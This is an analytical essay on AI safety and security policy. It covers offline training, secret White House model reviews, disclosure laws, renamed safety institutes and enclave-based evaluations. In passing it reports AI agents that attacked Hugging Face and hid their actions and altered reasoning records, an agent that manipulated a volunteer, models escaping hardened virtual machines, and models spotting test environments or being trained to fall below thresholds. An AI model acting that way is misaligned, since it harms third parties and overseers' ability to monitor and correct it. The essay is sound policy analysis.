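OpenAI announced on 23 October that its leading models would train without live internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). They use a stored copy of the web instead, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* extends the offline approach to evaluations.

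Stored copies of websites are probably good enough for practising how to search and read, but nobody answers messages sent through them, and they don't include changes made since they were copied. AISI's agent could not have put pressure on a real volunteer there. Testers can have another model play the volunteer, but the agent may treat a simulated person differently from a real one.

Models already look for signs that a test environment is fake, and they can misread those signs. Mythos 5 saw the year 2026 on real computers and took it as evidence that its surroundings were staged. A model that correctly recognised an old copy of the web as part of a test might behave better than it would outside the test, which would make it look safer than it is.

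Isolation also postpones some of the risk. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that will eventually work on the live internet gets access only after training, when it may be more capable. That order is still sensible, because the company can finish the model's safety training before letting it online under close supervision. AISI is taking a middle course. It wants network controls that keep tests as realistic as they need to be, and its testers will have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

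OpenAI had its strongest models attack the offline environment's new barriers, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better to discover these weaknesses in a deliberate test than through another company's incident report, but they show that a way to stop a run still matters. Since November, OpenAI has had a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If someone had given such an order as soon as the alarm came in September, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes instead of two and three-quarter hours.

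### Missing safeguards inside companies

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing on 29 September that companies often run powerful models internally with important safeguards off. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan as saying this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he did not name one. The day before the briefing, the two had published a paper on a future risk, AI speeding up its own development, with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Most of the briefing, however, was about problems that Chan and Manning thought companies already had.

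OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded in July that they had run their hacking tests without the usual safeguards. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" them. Anthropic said the tested models still had their safety training, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks.

Those replies can justify switching off a filter to test a model's maximum ability, but not leaving safeguards off when an employee uses the model for everyday programming. OpenAI said in August that it already monitored internal use of its leading models and now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If it follows that rule, it has addressed much of Chan's complaint for its most dangerous model, though outsiders can't confirm this unless an evaluator can check.

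Chan also doubted that the safety tests that companies publish before releasing a model reflect how they have used it. Apollo Research had raised a similar problem when it argued for embedded evaluators.

Monitoring may also be less reliable than OpenAI suggests. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide their actions and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI later ran its own monitors on the incident and found them very effective, but by then it knew what they should find.

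## How much safety information do governments and the law let stay secret?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI largely decided for themselves how much to publish about the incidents in their tests. Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to take some of that choice away from developers, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar aim. The White House has asked developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, but refuses to publish the rules of the review.

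### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The review comes from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gives the policy's aim as "AI innovation and security". The words "safe", "safety" and "trustworthy" don't appear in it, and "trusted" describes only the partners who get early access to models.

Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, makes the decision. NIST, the civilian agency that Biden had asked to write guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, is only consulted. Officials may share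 their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The public gets the model after the partners, so it may wait much longer. The White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

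Trump also ruled out licensing. Nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can legally refuse to take part, though it may not feel free to. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told 高 that the scheme amounts to soft compliance, because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. That is plausible, given that officials had forced Anthropic's models offline within two weeks of the order. A company that feels unfairly treated can't sue under the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

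Other parts of the order help defenders. Agencies must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. They must also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A staged release tends to leave organisations like these exposed.

### What a cyber threshold misses

The order's threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceives the people testing it, is not covered unless it is also good at cyberattacks. The strongest models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber threshold may well cover most of the models that worry people. But a hacking test won't show whether such a model gives dangerous advice about biology.

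A test of ability also does not show how a model will behave. A high hacking score would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. The order also ties the government's 30 days to a planned release, so a developer could indefinitely use a research model like the one behind most of that attack internally without access ever becoming due.

The framework may cover more than the order does. Axios' *Scoop* reports, citing people briefed on meetings at the White House, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. If those risks include biological weapons, the review could deal with more than hacking. But the same people said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and outsiders cannot read it.

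### Behind closed doors

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the government planned to give the details only to companies in the process. The order makes the tests and the threshold classified but not the framework, though it doesn't require the government to publish the framework. A White House official conceded this in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, saying of unclassified material "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

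Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people, who told Axios that the models would stay in high-security storage during the review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Those are sensible precautions against leaks. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem, and a company with a launch date has a reason to play down any problem found.

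The framework reportedly leaves out open models altogether (also reported in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). On safety grounds this looks backwards. A check before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. A practical argument for the exemption is that the best open-weight models come from China, and their developers were never likely to volunteer for an American review. Including open models would therefore mainly have burdened the American companies trying to compete with them. That argument weakens if American companies start publishing models with abilities that the NSA would want to test in a closed one.

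### The case for secrecy

Keeping a test secret can make it more accurate. Suppose the government reviews any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and a developer's new model solves 65. If the developer knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail six that it would otherwise solve, lowering its score to 59. The model would escape review but be just as dangerous in the hands of a criminal. Companies usually have a reason to inflate their test scores, but a test that triggers government scrutiny gives them a reason to fake low scores, which is easier.

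Foreign adversaries could also learn from the tests. The tasks might involve unfixed flaws in real systems, and the results would show which kinds of attack American models are good at and which kinds American agencies fear most. A hostile developer could train a model on the tasks.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, the answers and many of the results, but they hardly apply to the rest of the framework. An examination board keeps its questions secret until the exam, but it publishes the syllabus, the rules and the appeals procedure because knowing those doesn't help anyone cheat. The White House could likewise publish which office makes each decision, how long it has, what happens to a company that declines, and how a company can challenge a result.

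It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be secret. Publishing an exact score might help a developer stop just below it, but officials could describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A developer could not easily train a model to fall just short of that description, and adversaries would learn little from it.

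Companies have some security reason to hide the names of their trusted partners, since the names would help a hacker who wants an unreleased model find out who has it. Anthropic nevertheless named many of its partners when it restricted Mythos Preview. The names matter more when the government helps choose the partners, because getting a powerful model weeks before competitors is a valuable favour.

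### The case for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had signatories ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", but insisted that the government disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

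Their main argument is that the framework gives officials power over who may use an important technology, so the public needs to see the rules to judge whether officials follow them. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made the same complaint more bluntly, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. An earlier statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *White House to keep AI regulatory framework secret*, compared AI to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and savers need to know that their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison is apt because a saver can rely on a bank without knowing the code to its vault, but would have much less reason to rely on it if the banking rules were secret too.

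The signatories also argued that secrecy favours the largest companies. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same argument as the signatories. The secrecy puts a company whose next model might be covered at a real disadvantage, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have read the rules and helped to shape them. But many companies with less advanced models will probably never face a review, so the secrecy is mostly an inconvenience to them.

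Congress was considering its own rules at the time, and the signatories wanted legislators to read the framework first. This may be their best practical argument, because even a committee that can read secret material in closed session can't easily hold a public debate about whether to copy rules it isn't allowed to describe.

Secrecy can also hinder safety testing abroad. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose early access to some of the models it tests. A rule meant to improve security would then remove one of the few outside checks on those models.

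### The government's answer in court

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it also wanted to know the legal authority for the scheme. It argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and hasn't earned blind trust.

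The government responded to the lawsuit quickly but revealed little. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

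| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government offered as its record of the legal authority | 7 | The exemption for privileged government communications |
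| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified material. A few passages of the framework may quote the classified threshold. If so, the government would usually black out those passages and release the rest, but it maintained that it could not release any part of the seven pages.

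The messages to companies begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than five weeks before officials finished the framework. So the government was approving customers before it had finished its rules for doing so. It justified withholding these messages partly on the grounds that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Withholding them protects the companies' business, although the government says the lists were submitted for national security purposes.

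Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by early November, when the government's framework for reviewing AI models was still secret. The White House does publish some of its dealings with AI companies. In December it released deadlines for a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls a month later. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published items requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

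### Laws that make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include help with biological and other weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. The law covers more kinds of danger than the cyber threshold in Trump's order, but only when a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It does not cover a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time.

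New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

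All three allow developers to keep some information back.

| | What developers may leave out | Must they explain the cuts to readers? | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whatever is "necessary to protect" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No outsider automatically, though the company must keep it for five years |
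| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | "Appropriate redactions", for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy | No | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |
| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and "sensitive commercial information" | No | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's approach is better for readers. A company that removes something must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", so readers should at least learn whether it is protecting itself from hackers or from competitors. This comes close to the labels that would help readers of outside evaluators' reports. But a company can shorten the explanation if a full one would give too much away. No official routinely compares the published version with the original, so the state would normally need some reason to investigate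 before it found an unjustified redaction.

The European approach is better for the regulator because the AI Office gets the full documents, except what national security law forbids a company to share, and can check whether a cut from the published version was reasonable. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A summary can hide more than a redacted document, because readers of a well-written summary can't see that something is missing or how long it was, as they could with a black bar.

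A law could combine these approaches by requiring companies to publish a redacted document with reasons for the redactions, and to give the full text to a regulator, who could then check the reasons. New York's original bill combined publication with official access, but it did not make companies explain their redactions.

California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This fills some of the gap left by Trump's order, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about a dangerous internal model that the public never hears of. This secrecy is easier to defend than the White House's because anyone can read the law that created it and see what companies have to report.

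### What companies leave out

A duty to explain redactions is of limited use if a company writes one version of a document for the public and a more revealing one for itself. METR found such a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which a rule about redactions would not have revealed. METR could find it only because Anthropic had let it see both versions.

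The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the most systematic evidence on what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company has described its training data, its safety tests and the ways people use its model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The large American developers of leading models mostly scored in the middle or lower. Meta fell from 60 to 31.

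The average fell partly because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies that scored badly. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose than OpenAI from telling rivals how it trains its models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below the average even though they offered open-weight models.

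The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its model is safe or its statements are true. It also predates the first year of California's law, so it can't show whether the law has made companies more open. In the index, companies were most secretive about the data and computing power used in training, and about how people use the finished models and what effects this has. A description of training data could help a competitor and might invite a copyright lawsuit, and figures on harm to users could embarrass a company. Neither would be much use to someone trying to steal a model or break its safeguards.

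## Does the combined wording change what AI companies and public institutes do?

Before any of these laws existed, AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House about safety, security and trust. Two governments have since removed "safety" from the names of their institutes that test AI models. If such wording matters, it should affect how many people work on a problem, how much money they get, which tests they run or what they publish.

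A change that follows new wording may have another cause. Anthropic doubled the staff working on safeguards shortly before it released Fable 5, and the obvious reason was what the model could do, not a phrase the company had signed up to three years earlier. A government can also rename an institute and give it new priorities on the same day. To isolate the effect of the words, we would need to compare several similar institutes, some renamed and some not, with good records from before and after, but nobody has such data. The best evidence is one study of 16 companies and the history of two renamed institutes. It is enough to cast doubt on some strong claims about the wording, but not to show that the wording caused anything.

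### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the seven original signatories, the eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

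The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

| Heading | Average score for each promise | Points under the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Red teaming 35%, sharing information 53% | 51 of 112 (46%) |
| Security | Protecting model weights 17%, rewards for reporting flaws 34% | 19 of 80 (24%) |
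| Trust | Watermarks 92%, public reports 64%, research on societal risks 55%, work on problems such as climate change 35% | 183 of 288 (64%) |

The trust score is partly artificial because half the companies made no audio or image models, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. Without the watermarking promise, the trust score falls to 55%, still more than twice the security score.

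The paper's abstract gives a figure of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero, but a passage in the results gives 22.9%. The figures differ because the detailed table gives the software company Palantir all three points, on the grounds that it does not develop leading models, while the 17% is based on a score of zero for Palantir. Including Palantir's points raises the companies' total from 8 to 11 out of a possible 48 and reduces the number scoring zero from 11 to 10. The lower figure is more useful here, because Palantir's points are not evidence that it protected anything.

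The overall average of 53% gives every indicator the same weight, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects it more than rewards for reporting flaws, which have two. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the average is 49%.

### Neglect or secrecy

Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish any of this information. A zero on weight security therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have excellent protection that it keeps secret for security reasons. Even if everything the companies published is accurate, the share of weight-security indicators they actually met could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

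If the companies neglected security, making it one of the three headings did little good. If they worked hard on security without saying so, they met that aim at the expense of trustworthiness, because outsiders had no grounds for relying on their protection.

Eight of the 16 companies also scored zero on the promise about rewards for reporting flaws. Such rewards work only if people know about them, so companies have no security reason to hide them. Secrecy therefore can't explain these zeros, which makes neglect a more plausible explanation for some of the zeros on weights.

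Complete silence about weights is also hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with controlled access. These disclosures would be of little use to someone trying to steal the weights. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their security.

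Some companies scored zero for fairly innocent reasons. A company that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect, and Meta, which also scored zero, publishes the weights of many of its models. Wang and colleagues recommend fitting such promises to each company's role instead of asking every company to sign the same text.

### What the companies changed

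Wang and colleagues' study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it includes no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies have a good commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but the researchers suspect it scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

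Scoring also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed 76% of the time, and then discussed the rest. They found parts of the text very hard to apply, such as a promise to work on "protecting children". Meta got that point for its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is more likely to have resulted from the commitments. They asked companies to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards and practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, the month they signed. The founders may already have been planning it, though. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies got the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. They are also large developers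 with plenty of staff to write public documents, which could explain much of their lead.

Sharing information with the government was much rarer. Of the 16 companies that had signed essentially the same wording, only OpenAI and Anthropic got that point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

There is even less evidence about staff and money. A company passed the indicator on empowering its trust and safety team if it named the team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. None of the indicators measured how much a company spent on security compared with other safety work, so the scores don't show whether the wording led companies to move money from one aim to another. Later changes in resources are easier to trace to events than to the wording. For example, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring after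 its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Companies' safety frameworks suggest that company policies can include security without the combined phrase. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on frameworks for managing risks from advanced models. The title mentions only safety, but many of the company policies that METR reviewed also cover the security of model weights. Companies have their own reasons to protect valuable weights, and drafters can ask for security in the text even if the title doesn't mention it.

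### Britain's institute

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025, which makes it possible to compare what each did before and after.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| British areas of work | Dual-use capabilities, societal impacts including bias, safeguards and security, loss of control | Cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether AI behaves as intended), control, autonomy, influence on people, society's resilience |
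| British technical staff | 23, with a target of 50 to 60 | More than 100 |
| American mission | To advance "the science of AI safety" | To "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" |

The UK government first set out its institute's areas of work in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which put both safety and security "in scope". On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", but also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

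Ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle repeated that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He was wrong about bias, since the 2023 plan had included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Kyle said other government programmes dealt with bias, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition. But a competition is a poor substitute for an institute that can test leading models before release. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted several critics, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

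The Center for AI Policy warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that an institute concerned only with criminals and hostile states would neglect malfunctions in power grids or financial markets, which can happen without an attacker. It compared this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

The AI Security Institute has so far continued to work on unintended AI behaviour under its new name. Kyle's statement kept risks from "the models themselves" within its work, and it still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that the institute's first grant programme under the new name, worth £5 million, covered human oversight of autonomous systems as well as misuse. In July 2026, the institute discovered that an agent had tried to manipulate a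 real volunteer without being told to.

Some work on societal impacts continued too. Chris Summerfield, whom the AI Safety Institute hired to lead that work, was still a research director after it became the AI Security Institute. The institute has since published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, a subject that the 2023 plan listed alongside bias. It also publishes security work, including a finding that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

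The institute's growth is weak evidence that the new name had an effect. Well before the name changed, the institute had planned to more than double its technical staff. It now reports funding of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million in October 2026. But Britain had changed prime minister that July, and the new government had moved the institute into the Cabinet Office. AI models had also become much better at hacking. Either development could by itself explain the extra money, which was promised 20 months after the name changed.

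The Treasury's announcement shows what the new government considered urgent. Its four items for AI security came to £415 million, of which £295 million was for defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. The remaining £120 million went to the institute, which works on both safety and security.

A comparison with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also suggests that policy mattered more than names. In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed shifting the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The government pushed this second body in much the same direction without putting "security" in its name.

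The AI Security Institute has had no power over companies under either name. A minister told the House of Lords that it had access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons, in proceedings also carried by Westminster Brief, that the institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The 2023 plan had already stated that the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for release decisions. It could stop a release only if legislators gave it that power.

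### America's institute

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes the new mission and reports that in March NIST had told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Britain had dropped bias from its institute's work, whereas the US still included it but changed the kind of bias it focused on.

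The German Marshall Fund argues that American policy changed less than this language suggests. The Trump administration kept requirements for human oversight and risk management for high-impact uses of AI by federal agencies, in wording similar to Biden's. It told CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks. In May 2025 Trump signed a law against publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. Safety work continued, at least where officials could describe it in more specific terms.

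CAISI itself has done less well. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's work on AI, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

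A centre that tests models but doesn't publish may help officials with safety and security, but it gives everyone else very little reason to rely on its results. The White House's decision to run its own secret review of models in 2026 is a much better explanation for why CAISI doesn't publish than the loss of "safety" from its name. Britain's institute lost the same word four months earlier, and it has grown and kept publishing. Still, two institutes under very different governments are a poor basis for a general rule.

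Journalists also disagree on what to call CAISI's work. ABC News called it a center for AI safety, while Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) used "security", although neither word is in the centre's name. The bill Roll Call covered would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. This would probably protect its work better than another new name, because a later administration would find it harder to close or redirect the centre.

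### Does a loose meaning of "safety" weaken defence?

The most serious criticism of vague wording is that it makes it easier to put unreliable AI into military systems. Khlaaf and West (2025) make this criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of "safety" with looser ones. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

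They start with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop methods for calculating the risk of a technology and comparing it with a limit that society would accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers could estimate the danger, but Starr thought a democracy had to decide how much was acceptable.

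AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have therefore set their own, and have used fear of China and speculation about human extinction to justify adopting AI quickly. Terms such as "red teaming" and "safety case" make a system sound as though it has met the standards of a nuclear plant or an aircraft, when it has passed a much weaker check. If the armed forces rely on that check, a policy meant to strengthen national security may weaken it by leaving them with systems that fail unpredictably or that an enemy can hack.

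One way to set a limit is to require only that AI do as well as the average person. Khlaaf and West reject this for military systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. Suppose a thousand analysts and a thousand copies of one model each misread 1% of satellite images, so the model meets the limit. The analysts will often misread different images and can catch each other's mistakes, but the copies may all misread the same ones. An enemy who discovers which images fool the model can exploit them every time.

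The first part of their argument, about language, has good support. For example, OpenAI admits that the safety cases it has proposed would be less rigorous than those in aviation. This admission makes its use of the term honest, but a reader who sees only the term "safety case" could easily overestimate the evidence behind it.

The second part, about its effect on defence, is much harder to confirm. The clearest evidence would be a case where a military authority approved an AI system because of the developer's safety tests after it had failed the usual engineering standard, or lowered the standard to let it pass. Neither renaming provides such a case. Britain's institute said in 2023 that it would not declare any system "safe" on the basis of its tests, which should make it harder for the armed forces to treat those tests as approval. Its later partnership with the defence laboratory could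 improve scrutiny of military AI or merely make such systems easier to approve, and the announcement alone doesn't show which.

In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial checks "under the banner of security". Changing "safety" to "security" in the institute's name does not prevent such checks. She wants evaluations that meet the standards for safety-critical systems and are insulated from partnerships with industry, but the British government announced a new agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the renaming.

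Competition with China could also explain any fall in standards. A government that badly wants AI weapons could accept weak tests whatever it calls them. Governments also set some limits themselves rather than leaving them all to developers. Under Trump's 2026 order, the NSA decides which models meet the cyber threshold, although the threshold is classified, which is far from the public decision that Starr had in mind.

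### Broad words and coalitions

People who defend broad wording can accept most of this and still think such wording is useful. It probably helped the 2024 UN resolution win its many backers, and it can let technical staff keep working on a problem after politicians lose interest in the problem's old name.

The international network of AI safety institutes may be an example. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United States remains a member along with eight other countries and the EU. Dropping "safety" may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and if so, the change preserved cooperation that might otherwise have ended. But the new name describes what the members do rather than making a broader promise, and they can agree on how to measure a model while disagreeing about which results should worry them.

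The German Marshall Fund also favours narrower language. It advises European officials to approach Washington about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, because "AI safety" has become politically contentious. This suggests that governments that distrust each other's slogans can work together better on specific problems than under a broad phrase, even if the broad phrase helps a resolution gather signatures.

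Some practitioners doubt that the names matter much. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, called earlier policy "largely ineffective anyway" and so thought a new name would change little. That is too dismissive of Britain's institute, which had begun testing models before their release while "safety" was still in its name. His warning against strict boundaries between kinds of harm is more persuasive, because the same weakness in a model can produce a biased answer or a dangerous one.

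"Safety" has returned to British policy, though the AI Security Institute has kept its name. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety and asked the institute to propose standards for it. The institute had warned him in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for the agreement: people can control AI systems, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". These aims cover safety, trustworthiness and security without using the combined phrase, and most are specific enough to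 check later whether a government or company has met them.

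## Can technical and institutional design reduce the conflicts?

Burnham's four aims include letting independent experts check AI developers' work and keeping AI away from bad actors. These two aims conflict whenever the experts need to see something that an attacker could use. Several tools can ease the conflict by letting someone check a claim without seeing the secret information it depends on, and companies and researchers have begun trying them on language models.

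### Tests inside secure hardware

An evaluator who sends test prompts to a company's model takes a risk, because the company could train its next model on them, even by accident, and make the next score meaningless. The company takes a bigger risk if it hands over its weights. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that works roughly like this:

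1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expected.
4. The company sends in its model and the evaluator sends in the prompts, both encrypted. Each side approves the other's code. A side can hide parts of its code if the enclave limits those parts to functions that can't send data out.
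5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever is supposed to get it, and shuts down.

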